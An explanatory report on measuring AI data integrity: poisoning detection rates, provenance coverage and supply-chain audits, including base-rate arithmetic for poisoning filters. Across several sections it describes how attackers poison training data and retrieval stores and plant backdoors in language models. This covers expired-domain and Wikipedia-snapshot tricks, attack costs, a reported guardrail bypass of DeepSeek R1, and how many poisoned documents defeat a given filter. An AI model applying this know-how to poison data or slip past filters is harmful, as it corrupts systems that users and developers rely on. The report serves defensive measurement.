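# Measuring data integrity in AI systems: poisoning detection rate, provenance coverage and supply-chain audit frequency

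## Data integrity, poisoning and what an indicator is

Data has integrity when it is authentic and nobody has changed or planted it without authorisation. This matters for artificial intelligence because a system's behaviour depends on its data. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous body of text, and many models also look up documents when they answer a question. Anyone who can tamper with that text can change what the system does without touching its code. Deliberate tampering of this kind is called data poisoning.

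Organisations that build or buy AI systems want to know whether their data is sound, and often have to show others that it is. Three main measures could help them do this. The poisoning detection rate is the share of poisoned items that a defence catches. Provenance coverage is the share of data that has an adequate record of where it came from, who has held it and how it changed. Supply-chain audit frequency is how often someone inspects the suppliers of data, models and software. All three depend on what counts as a breach of integrity, which is not obvious.

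### Integrity and quality

Information security traditionally aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that systems work when people need them. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) gives an AI example of a threat to each: a thief steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), an attacker builds a hidden behaviour into a model, and a flood of traffic knocks out a data centre. They argue that integrity gets too little attention. Companies already have a financial reason to protect availability, because outages immediately cost them revenue, and there is already a published framework for defending weights against theft.

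Definitions of data integrity overlap but differ in scope. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *data integrity* entry covers unauthorised alteration of data in storage, processing or transit. A newer definition under the glossary's *DI* entry adds accidental change and loss, so a failing disk can also breach integrity.

Definitions also differ on whether integrity covers the trustworthiness of the data's source, and this difference matters more for AI. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* page, from a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a note from an industrial-control standard that limits the term to whether data values stay constant and treats the trustworthiness of their source as a separate matter. By that definition, an exact copy of a web page written by an attacker has perfect integrity. US federal law, as quoted by NIST, includes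 authenticity in the meaning of integrity. This wider definition is more useful for AI because a poisoned document may not have changed since the attacker wrote it.

Cryptographic hashes, a common safeguard, have the same gap. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, recommends hashes for detecting tampering in storage and transmission. A matching hash is good evidence that the file hasn't changed since the original hash was computed, but it doesn't show whether the file was already poisoned by then.

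Data quality is a separate property from integrity, and means that data is accurate, complete and fit for its use. The terms overlap in practice, and the *data integrity* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary includes an expectation of data quality among its meanings. Suppose a fraudulent email in a spam filter's training set is labelled "legitimate". This is a quality fault if an annotator clicked the wrong button, but an integrity fault if an attacker planted the label. The record can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing its history, which is much of the reason to keep provenance records.

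The NSA guidance distinguishes malicious changes from honest errors, accidental duplicates and data drift, the gradual change in the inputs that a deployed system receives. As a rule of thumb, it treats gradual changes in performance as a sign of drift and abrupt, dramatic ones as a sign of an attack. This seems reasonable for crude attacks, but it does not help detect hidden behaviour that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

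### One document's way into a system

A dataset publisher may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Each user of the list then downloads the current version of each page. If a listed domain lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve a different page to everyone who downloads later, which is called split-view poisoning. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough control to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a large public dataset of images and captions.

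If the same text were on Wikipedia, an attacker could exploit the timing of the site's snapshots. Wikipedia publishes these twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before one is taken, and the published copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it soon after. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that such edits could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. These figures come from 2023 research into what an attacker could do, and are not counts of actual attacks.

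A publisher can defeat the expired-domain trick by attaching a hash to every item on the list, if users check the hashes. Pages that a crawler picks up from the open web have no agreed original to hash, and legitimate pages change all the time.

After the page is collected, software removes duplicates, filters out junk and stores what is left. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), a paper from an industry group, warns that a compromised software package could silently modify training data, and that anyone with write access to the storage could do the same. It also describes mixture weights, the proportions in which developers blend their sources, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who alters those proportions changes what the model learns without altering any document,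 so an indicator that counts tampered documents would not detect the change.

From storage the page can go to any of several places.

- **Pre-training.** The model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge quantity of raw text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of 520 billion parameters efficiently could take 11 trillion tokens. Nobody reads that much text, and the tampering has usually happened before it arrives.
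- **Fine-tuning.** The model then trains on much smaller and better material: example answers that people have written, and human judgements of which of two answers is better. Someone might turn the hobbyist's page into one of the example answers. Because this stage can draw on a large number of human contributors, an attacker may simply be one of them.
- **A retrieval store.** In retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the page into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and files it in a database. When a user asks a question, the system fetches the closest chunks and hands them to the model with the question. An attacker can edit the page before the store next copies it, or tamper with the conversion step so that the system fetches the wrong chunks.

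Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage. They describe an attacker who can modify documents that a model will read later as having "resource control", which the attacker uses for indirect prompt injection, meaning hiding instructions in material that the model reads. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. For measuring integrity, it makes more sense for "data poisoning" to cover planted material in both training data and retrieval stores, since an organisation needs to catch it in both. A poisoned page in a retrieval store can act only while the system is able to fetch it, but a poisoned training document affects the model's weights, and deleting the document afterwards does not undo that.

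Planted text has reportedly compromised a model at least once. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, the text reached the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. They cite a write-up that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim deserves some caution.

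### What poisoning does to a system

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by what the attacker wants from it.

Availability poisoning degrades a system's overall performance. The name refers to the damage to the system's availability, although the attacker causes it by breaching the integrity of the data. In an early example, researchers built spam emails full of words common in legitimate mail, and a spam filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and began to block real messages. Label flipping is a cruder method in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, though it may take a large percentage of poisoned samples to do general damage. These attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures such as accuracy.

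Targeted poisoning changes the system's output only on a few chosen cases. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, and antivirus software then labels it, so the attacker designs files that will mislead the model even when labelled correctly. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

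A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The first poisoning attack of this kind, BadNets in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the hidden behaviour can be anything from writing insecure code to dropping all safety restrictions. An attacker may need very few documents to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 were enough.

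Backdoors are the hard case for any indicator because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal system. Methods that clean training data work less well when the attacker controls only a relatively small fraction of it. Vassilev and colleagues also report a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. Any claim to detect backdoors therefore depends on such an assumption, whether or not it is stated.

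Few cases of poisoning have been documented outside laboratories, and Vassilev and colleagues say that real attacks are difficult to mount because they require control over the training process. Their examples are the Tay chatbot, which Microsoft took down in 2016 after users had fed it poisoned conversation for less than a day; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. The small number of known cases is weak evidence of safety, though, because a successful backdoor goes unnoticed.

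### The links of the supply chain

Few organisations collect all their own data or build all their own models. An organisation's AI supply chain is the set of outside parties and components it relies on.

Data sellers and crawler operators supply raw data. Annotators, often contractors, write labels, example answers and preference judgements. Public hubs host datasets and pretrained models that anyone can download, and most hubs also let anyone upload. Software packages collect and clean the data and train the models, and each package usually depends on others. Storage providers hold the results between stages, and retrieval adds suppliers for the database and the software that searches it.

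Ready-trained models are part of the data supply chain, because whoever downloads one inherits the effects of training data they have never seen. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in such models survived both fine-tuning by the new owner and additional safety training. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poison can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromised data.

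The Coalition for Secure AI adds that the number of parties involved makes it hard to tell who is responsible when something fails. This is one reason buyers ask suppliers for numbers.

### From a count to an indicator

Suppose a security team reports that it blocked 40 poisoned files. That is 80% of the total if 50 poisoned files arrived, but only 1% if 4,000 did. If the count rises to 80 the next quarter, the filter may have improved, or an unchanged filter may have faced twice as many attacks.

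To turn the count into an indicator, the team also has to state a numerator, denominator, unit, period, target and method. The numerator is the number of poisoned files caught, and the denominator is the number present. The unit is the file, which matters because one file may hold a single line and another a whole book. The period might be July to September, and the target might be 95%. The denominator is difficult to measure because if the team could list every poisoned file present, it would have removed them all. One way around this is a seeded test, in which testers plant files they know are poisoned and count how many the filter catches.

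General security practice draws the same distinctions. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) defines a measure as a quantifiable and objective value, and a metric as something designed to track progress against a set target. Key performance indicators are one type of metric. The guide's template for documenting a measure includes its scope, formula, target, data source and date, and the guide advises that, where possible, different people should collect and own the data. It also gives an example that parallels the 40 files. The average time taken to fix a vulnerability is more informative about how efficiently an organisation patches than the number it fixed in a year.

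Schroeder and colleagues also separate implementation measures, which track whether a control is in place, from effectiveness measures, which track whether it works. By that division, provenance coverage and audit frequency are implementation measures, and only the detection rate is a direct attempt to measure effectiveness.

A number can have all of these parts and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a number measures what people say it measures, and it is separate from precision. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose main goal is to keep its public website running, but which chooses to count port scans per day (a port scan is an automated probe for ways into a computer). The count may be accurate, but it is not relevant to the goal. Their other example is the fake phishing emails that many companies send to staff to record how many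 people fall for them. A badly designed fake can produce a better score while revealing less about whether staff would recognise a well-made one. A seeded test has the same weakness. If a filter catches 95 of 100 clumsy planted files, its detection rate on those files is 95%, but its rate against a careful attacker is unknown.

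## Which indicators have been proposed, and by whom

Most advice from government agencies and industry groups on protecting AI data recommends controls without providing ways to measure them. International standards on data quality more often give formulas, but these mostly cover errors and gaps rather than deliberate tampering. The three main indicators (poisoning detection rate, provenance coverage and supply-chain audit frequency) therefore don't come from a single source. Neither the NSA guidance nor the data-level measures in the two closest ISO standards adopt them as a set.

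### Four classes of measure

Schroeder and colleagues divide measures into four classes, which are implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact. Provenance coverage and audit frequency are implementation measures, while the poisoning detection rate is an effectiveness measure. Efficiency measures show how quickly a control gives useful feedback and how quickly someone acts on it. Impact measures show what security does for the organisation as a whole, including the cost of incidents, fines, and public trust gained or lost.

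Two of the less prominent indicators for data integrity measure efficiency: the time from planting to discovery and the time from discovery to removal.

Average time to discovery has a serious flaw, because it includes only poison that somebody has discovered. If a filter catches ten crude files within a day and misses an eleventh for three years, the average stays under a day until someone finds the eleventh. A seeded test avoids this problem, because the testers know when they planted each item and can report how many were still undetected after, say, 90 days.

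The time to remove poisoned data depends on what counts as removal. Deleting a poisoned page from a retrieval store may be enough if the deletion reaches every copy. If a model has already trained on the page, the measured time should arguably continue until the organisation retrains or withdraws the model.

The yearly cost of poisoning incidents could serve as an impact measure, but it is hard to interpret while so few incidents are known. A company could report a cost of zero because its defences are excellent or because it has never looked for poisoning.

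An indicator's class depends on what it counts, not on its name. A company that counts its supplier audits is measuring implementation. If it plants faults and calculates the share of audits that find them, it is measuring effectiveness. Similarly, the share of documents with a provenance record measures implementation. To measure whether the records work, staff could pick 100 documents at random, try to trace each one back to its origin, and calculate the share of successful traces.

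Schroeder and colleagues expect organisations to start with implementation measures and keep them permanently, because these measures record what exists and what needs improvement. Once the controls are in place, they expect the emphasis to broaden to the other three classes. An organisation that reports only coverage and audit counts year after year has not broadened its emphasis in this way.

### Formulas in the ISO standards

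In 2008, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 25012, a joint data quality standard. It lists fifteen characteristics of good data, including accuracy, completeness and traceability, but not integrity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the standard as one of three frameworks that most quality programmes refer to, and adds that none of the three was written for training data.

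Traceability is the characteristic closest to provenance. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey, treats data as traceable to the extent that it has an audit trail showing when someone accessed or changed it. Traceability in this sense is narrower than provenance, because the audit trail could begin on the day the data arrives. For example, a web page written by an attacker could have a perfect trail from the moment a company downloaded it.

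Two further standards quantify the characteristics. The first, ISO/IEC 25024 (ISO/IEC, 2015), covers structured data held in a computer system, such as the rows and columns of a database. It sets no ranges for grading the results, on the grounds that acceptable values depend on the system and its users. A company that scored 60% on one of its measures would therefore have no official basis for calling that good or bad.

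The second is ISO/IEC 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). It keeps traceability and adds nine characteristics, including auditability. Integrity is missing from this list too. The European standards body CEN approved the text without changes as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which obliges CEN's members to make it a national standard.

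In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) reviewed the measures in both standards that apply to the data itself. Their list has no poisoning detection rate and no measure of traceability. It does have two measures of auditability, "audited records" and "auditable records", which are the closest data-level measures in either standard to supply-chain audit frequency. But these count records in a dataset, while audit frequency counts inspections of suppliers over time, so a company could audit every record once and never inspect the supplier again.

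Most of the measures share one formula:

X = A / B

A is the number of elements that meet a requirement, and B is the number of elements to which the requirement applies. Jung and colleagues argue that the standards are hardly used because they do not specify how to obtain A. The measure of syntactic accuracy, for example, is the number of items with syntactically accurate values divided by the number that should have them, but the standard gives no method for deciding whether a value is syntactically accurate.

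Jung and colleagues specify four things to make a measure usable. The subject is what receives the score, such as a column or a whole table. The units are the elements to count. The condition is the test applied to each unit, which can give partial credit between 0 and 1. The reference is any outside information the test needs. For a column of temperatures, the units might be the filled cells, the reference an allowed range, and the condition that each value falls inside it. The score is the sum of the credits divided by the number of units.

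The same formula can give very different scores depending on what counts as an audit. Suppose auditors have read 7,000 of a dataset's 10,000 records in full, checked only the file details of another 2,000, and not looked at the rest. The share of audited records is 70% if only a full reading counts, 90% if any check counts, and 80% if a partial check earns half credit.

Jung and colleagues also sort the measures by what they require. Some need only the data, some need parameters that software can learn from clean data or an expert can set, and some need a human judgement that nobody can automate. They put both auditability measures in the first group because they assume the dataset already contains the audit information. The calculation is then trivial, but it doesn't check whether that information is accurate, so marking every row as audited without opening any records would bring the score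 to 100%.

They put another measure, "source credibility", in the second group. It is relevant to provenance because knowing where data came from is of limited use without some idea of whether the source is trustworthy. But measuring it requires reference data or an expert's judgement, which limits how reliable the score can be.

They also report the score as undefined, rather than zero, when there are no units to count. By the same logic, a filter that received no poisoned files during a quarter has no detection rate for that quarter, and reporting 100% would be wrong.

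### What happened when researchers tested the quality measures

Jung and colleagues implemented 20 of the ISO measures and tested them by deliberately damaging data. None of the 20 concerns auditability or the credibility of sources, but the results help in judging whether a good score is any evidence that data has not been poisoned.

Their main test used a 1,000-row table that researchers often use to evaluate data-cleaning software. They split it into five parts, trained the measures on four undamaged parts to recognize normal data, then introduced errors into up to half of each affected column in the fifth part and scored it. They repeated this for each part. The errors included missing values, typing mistakes, extreme numbers, and "swaps", in which another value from the same column replaces the correct one.

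Swaps are the closest of these to careful poisoning, because each individual value still looks legitimate. Syntactic accuracy, which measures whether values belong to the set seen in the clean data, fell by 0.488 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when half the values had typing mistakes, but by only 0.004 when half were swaps. Semantic consistency fell by 0.887 under swaps because it checks relationships between columns, such as whether a postcode belongs with a city. So some quality measures can detect values that are plausible but wrong, at least when the errors break a relationship that holds in the clean data.

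An attacker has advantages that these tests do not reproduce. Jung and colleagues scattered most of their errors at random, but an attacker can choose which records to change and can keep the relationships between columns intact. The measures also learned from unaltered data. If the reference data already contains poison, a measure may learn to treat it as normal.

Jung and colleagues also found that the scores fell along with the performance of a model that used the data. This is good evidence that the measures capture something important about ordinary errors, but much weaker evidence that they do so for backdoors. A backdoor can leave ordinary performance unchanged, so a measure that closely follows performance could miss it.

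One measure, "risk of data inconsistency", improved as the data got worse. It gives higher scores to columns with fewer repeated values, and typing mistakes create new, unique values. When half the values had typing mistakes, the score rose by 0.376. Jung and colleagues explain that the measure suits identifiers, which should be unique, but not columns of categories.

They propose that any measure's score should fall as errors of the relevant kind increase and stay stable when other kinds of error increase. It would be reasonable to hold integrity indicators to the same standard. To test a poisoning indicator, testers would have to plant realistic poisoned data in increasing amounts and check that the indicator changes in response.

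### Controls that could become indicators

In a footnote to their guidance, the NSA and its partners use the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which is the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, pedigree and lineage, and because it conforms to the rules about how it relates to other data. "Degree" suggests something measurable, but the guidance sets no target for provenance coverage or detection rate and no fixed interval between audits.

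The NSA's guidance contains controls that convert easily into ratios. It recommends that dataset publishers attach a hash to every raw item and periodically collect the items again to check whether they have changed. An auditor could then calculate the share of datasets that were re-hashed on schedule. The guidance doesn't set the schedule, so a publisher who planned one check every five years and carried it out would score 100%.

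The NSA also recommends digitally signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign each revision. A digital signature is a code that lets a recipient confirm who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. An organisation could report the share of its files, such as datasets and models, that carry a signature. It would be better to count only those whose signature somebody verified before use, because an unchecked signature offers no protection. Even a valid signature shows only that a known party approved the file, and that party may not have noticed that it was poisoned.

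Some of the advice ties checks to events, which avoids having to choose an interval. The NSA recommends verifying the training database's certificate each time a training run uses it, and aborting the run for a full audit if the check fails. The matching indicator is the share of training runs that began with a successful check. This seems harder to inflate than a count of "regular" audits, since the organisation cannot improve it by planning fewer checks. It would still not show whether poisoned data had entered the database with proper approval.

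For pages crawled from the open web, the NSA considers it insufficient to decide ad hoc which domains to trust, and suggests looking for agreement between sources instead. A developer might use an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. The developer could report the share of items that meet this condition, but would need to justify the number of sites required, and one attacker may control several.

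The NSA considers it impractical at present to prescribe precise methods for removing malicious data from web-scale collections, and describes filtering as "a best-effort endeavor". It says dataset curators and model providers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence such as test results. A detection rate would be an obvious result to report, but the NSA does not specify which attacks to test or what score to require.

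The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest, a structured list of the training data that records each source and its exact version, point of origin, hashes, token counts and any processing of the raw data. The manifest should also cover validation and fine-tuning data. A company with such a manifest could calculate provenance coverage by source or by token. The Coalition also recommends signing checkpoints, the saved states of a partly trained model, and verifying them before the next stage of training. It wants a cryptographic record of mixture weights, the proportions in which sources are blended. If a company counted these records as artifacts, its share of signed artifacts would also reflect protection against tampering with those proportions.

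*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, recommends security controls based on the risks of each system, using a user's answers to a set of questions. This is sensible for choosing controls, but it would be a poor basis for comparing organisations. Two companies that have each adopted 100% of their recommended controls may have adopted different controls because they gave different answers.

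### The proposals compared

In the table below, "derived" marks an indicator that one can build from a recommended control or a general class of measure. The ISO formulas follow the usual ratio.

| Indicator | Formula | Class | Proposer | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning detection rate | Poisoned items caught ÷ poisoned items present | Effectiveness | General detection statistic; NSA asks for filter test results without naming a formula | Government guidance |
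| Provenance coverage | Data with an adequate provenance record ÷ all data, in a stated unit | Implementation | Derived from NSA and Coalition for Secure AI | Government guidance, industry paper |
| Supply-chain audit frequency | Audits of a stated depth per supplier, dataset or component in a stated period | Implementation | Derived from NSA | Government guidance |
| Audited records | Records audited ÷ records in scope | Implementation | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | International standard |
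| Auditable records | Records that an auditor could check ÷ records in scope | Implementation | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | International standard |
| Datasets re-hashed on schedule | Datasets re-checked on time ÷ datasets due for a check | Implementation | Derived from NSA | Government guidance |
| Artifacts signed and verified | Artifacts with a signature verified before use ÷ artifacts used | Implementation | Derived from NSA and Coalition for Secure AI | Government guidance, industry paper |
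| Training runs with a certificate check | Runs that began with a successful check ÷ all runs | Implementation | Derived from NSA | Government guidance |
| Corroborated web items | Items found on a stated number of sites ÷ all items | Implementation | Derived from NSA | Government guidance |
| Time from planting to discovery | Average of discovery date minus planting date | Efficiency | Derived from Schroeder and colleagues | Government guidance |
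| Time to remove | Average of removal date minus discovery date | Efficiency | Derived from Schroeder and colleagues | Government guidance |
| Cost of poisoning incidents | Total cost in a stated period | Impact | Derived from Schroeder and colleagues | Government guidance |

Eight of the twelve indicators in the table show whether a control is in place, and only the detection rate directly shows whether one works. This is probably because controls are easier to count. A company can list its signed files from its own records, but to calculate a detection rate it has to know about poisoned data that its defences missed.

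The "derived" entries also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever does the measuring. Schroeder and colleagues want a security measure to give the same result regardless of who takes it. That is unlikely when two companies each decide what makes a provenance record adequate or an audit deep enough, so their percentages are not comparable even if the indicators have the same names.

Someone reporting to a board may prefer a single data integrity score, which requires converting the measures to a common scale. Detection rate and coverage run from 0 to 1, but audit frequency has no upper limit, so it has to be converted to something like the share of planned audits that took place. Some ISO measures count risks, so 0 is the best result, and Jung and colleagues reverse these before reporting them with the others.

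The larger problem is that an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a company catches 40% of planted poison, has provenance records for 98% of its data and has carried out all of its planned audits. With equal weights its score is 79%, which looks respectable even though its filter missed most of the poison. The score depends on the weights, and choosing them means judging which failures matter most. A buyer should treat a vendor's composite score as that vendor's own proposal, and ask for the separate figures, the weights, and evidence that the score drops when an independent tester plants poison.

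## Poisoning detection rate: definition and arithmetic

Suppose a company is about to train a language model on 250 million documents, and an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents among them, or one in every million. The company runs a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The corpus is hypothetical, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes.

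Poison is so rare here that almost everything the filter flags is clean, even though both of its percentages sound excellent. An attacker can still get a backdoor past the filter by planting more documents, and the company has no direct way to check whether the 99% is true.

### The two-by-two table

Every document is either poisoned or clean, and the filter either flags it or doesn't. The counts below are expected values, rounded to whole documents.

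| | Poisoned | Clean | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 248 | 2,499,998 | 2,500,246 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 247,499,752 | 247,499,754 |
| All | 250 | 249,999,750 | 250,000,000 |

The poisoning detection rate comes from the "Poisoned" column, where the filter flagged 248 of the 250 documents. The false positive rate comes from the "Clean" column and is the share of clean documents that the filter flagged. Precision comes from the "Flagged" row and is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 248 out of 2,500,246, or about 1 in 10,000.

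Other fields use different names for these ratios. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) uses sensitivity, recall and true positive rate for the ratio this report calls the detection rate, and gives positive predictive value as another name for precision.

Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter sorts correctly, is nearly useless for this purpose. The company's filter is 99% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate.

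### Why most flags are wrong

Clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by a million to one, so 1% of the clean documents is a far larger number than 99% of the poisoned ones. If π is the share of documents that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The false-positive rate f must be about as low as the poisoned share π for half of the flags to be correct. If the filter wrongly flagged one clean document per million, it would raise about 250 false flags alongside the 248 true ones.

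Because the formula includes π, precision measured on one dataset does not carry over to another with a different π. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large the resulting error can be. They used a finance detector that treated each sudden move in the price of stock-market futures as a sign of an official economic announcement, and they checked its detections against the official calendars. On scheduled Federal Reserve meeting days, which always had an announcement, none of the detections was false. On a broad range of business days, about a tenth of which had the announcement in question, 81.7% were false. Someone who had tested the detector only on meeting days and the first Friday of each month, when announcements were also common, would have expected a precision of about 95.5% on the business days. The actual precision was 18.3%, close to the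 17.7% that the formula predicts.

A test of a poisoning filter can mislead in the same way. On a test set that is half poisoned, the company's filter would have a precision of 99%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that inflating the share of attacks in a test can make precision misleading, and that malware experiments usually assume far more malware than users encounter.

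The harm from low precision depends on what the company does with the flagged documents. If it deletes them all, it loses 1% of its corpus. That loss may be acceptable unless the false flags fall mostly on a valuable type of text, such as code. If people review every flag at one minute each, the work would take more than 40,000 hours, or about 20 years for one full-time reviewer.

The company also couldn't tell from the number of flags whether anyone had attacked it. A clean corpus would produce about 2.5 million flags, give or take roughly 1,600 by chance, and the attack adds only 248. Testing a filter on data with no poison is therefore worthwhile. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports such a test of its filter for images and captions. The filter removed between 5% and 10% of the clean examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of sources, losses that a company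 would leave out if it published only detection rates.

Existing detectors seem far from one false flag per million. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put most machine-learning systems for detecting network intrusions at around one false alarm per hundred, with rare exceptions at one per thousand. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches over 90% of poisoning in one configuration, and reports that tuning it to minimise false alarms can bring the false positive rate below 10%. A 10% rate would produce 25 million false flags in the hypothetical corpus. The comparison is a little unfair, because that detector checks the handful of documents a system fetches to answer a question, where poison may be much more common than in a whole training corpus.

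A tester would also need about 3 million clean documents, with no false flags among them, to show with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is below one per million. If the tester checks only 10,000 clean documents and finds no false flags, the same confidence level only puts the rate below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 75,000 false flags in the corpus.

Those documents also have to resemble the data that the filter will process in use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier mistake of this kind in testing a detector for poisoned "memory", the notes that an AI agent stores and reads again later. The original false positive rate came from sessions in which a defence had stopped an attack. On ordinary sessions, the detector wrongly flagged 24.7% when consulting the memory was optional and 57.6% when it was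 mandatory. It flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending something, which is normal behaviour.

### What the area under the curve hides

Many filters give each document a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more poison but also flags more clean documents. Researchers often plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They then summarise the filter's performance by the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

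The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Even with an area of 0.99, a poisoned document in the hypothetical corpus has, on average, 2.5 million clean documents scoring above it.

The thresholds the company could use barely affect the area. If it can tolerate at most one false flag per million clean documents, it can use only the leftmost millionth of the plot, which contributes at most 0.000001 to the area. One filter might catch all of the poison within that limit and another none of it, and their areas could still be the same to five decimal places.

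Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend plotting precision against the detection rate instead of using a ROC curve. A filter that guesses at random appears as a flat line at the true share of positives, which in this corpus is one in a million, so the reader can see how hard the task is. This works only if the plot uses a realistic share of poison. If half the test set is poisoned, the precision curve overstates the filter's performance as much as the ROC curve does.

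### Documents, campaigns and models

The two-by-two table counts documents, but the company may care more about how many attacks it stopped or whether the finished model has a backdoor. The detection rate can be very different for each.

A campaign here means the set of documents that one attacker plants for one purpose. Suppose the 250 documents came from five campaigns by different attackers, one with 210 near-identical pages and four with 10 documents each. A filter that catches all the near-identical pages and nothing else has caught 84% of the documents but only 20% of the campaigns.

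The campaign rate can also be higher than the document rate, if catching one document counts as catching the campaign. A filter that catches a random 2% of poisoned documents will catch at least one from a campaign of 250 more than 99% of the time. This helps the company only if a reviewer recognises that document among the false flags and uses it to find the rest.

Research on phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords, has produced figures that differ depending on what is counted. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) estimated that two lists of phishing sites together captured about 40% of scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses used. Neither percentage is wrong, but a publisher who wanted to look effective would prefer the 80%. *How hard can it be to measure phishing?* (Moore and Clayton, 2010) describes firms that counted hundreds of web addresses as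 separate attacks when all led to the same page on one hacked machine.

The share of attacks that fail to produce a backdoor matters most to anyone who will use the model. Souly and colleagues saw no successful attack with 100 poisoned documents. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which may well be too few to produce a backdoor, while one that catches 99% of 25,000 leaves 250, which is enough. The first filter has a much lower detection rate by document but is more likely to keep the backdoor out. A detection rate by document is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the attack.

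Some published rates narrow the denominator further. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) defines a "filtering rate" that covers only the poisoned documents a system retrieves before the defence acts. That is reasonable for judging the answers to a set of test questions, but it does not measure detection of poisoned documents that none of the questions retrieved.

### How many documents the attacker has to plant

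If 250 poisoned documents have to survive the filter, and the filter catches a share d of them, the attacker has to plant:

n = 250 / (1 − d)

| Detection rate | Documents to plant | Compared with a corpus of 250 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.001% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 2,500,000 | 1% |

Each additional nine in the detection rate multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must submit by ten. Going from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore matters far more than going from 50% to 60%, which only raises the number from 500 to 625. The share of poison the filter misses is arguably a better figure to publish than the share it catches.

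The formula gives an average, so an attacker who plants 25,000 documents has only about an even chance that 250 or more will survive, and would need to plant about 28,000 to raise that chance above 95%.

Having to supply 25,000 documents may not be a serious obstacle for an attacker. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the $60 attack on the image dataset COYO-700M, which the NSA guidance mentions, would have given the attacker control of 0.01% of the data, the same share as 25,000 documents in this corpus. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that well-timed edits to Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is more than the 0.1% an attacker would need to get past a 99.9% filter, although the estimate is an upper limit.

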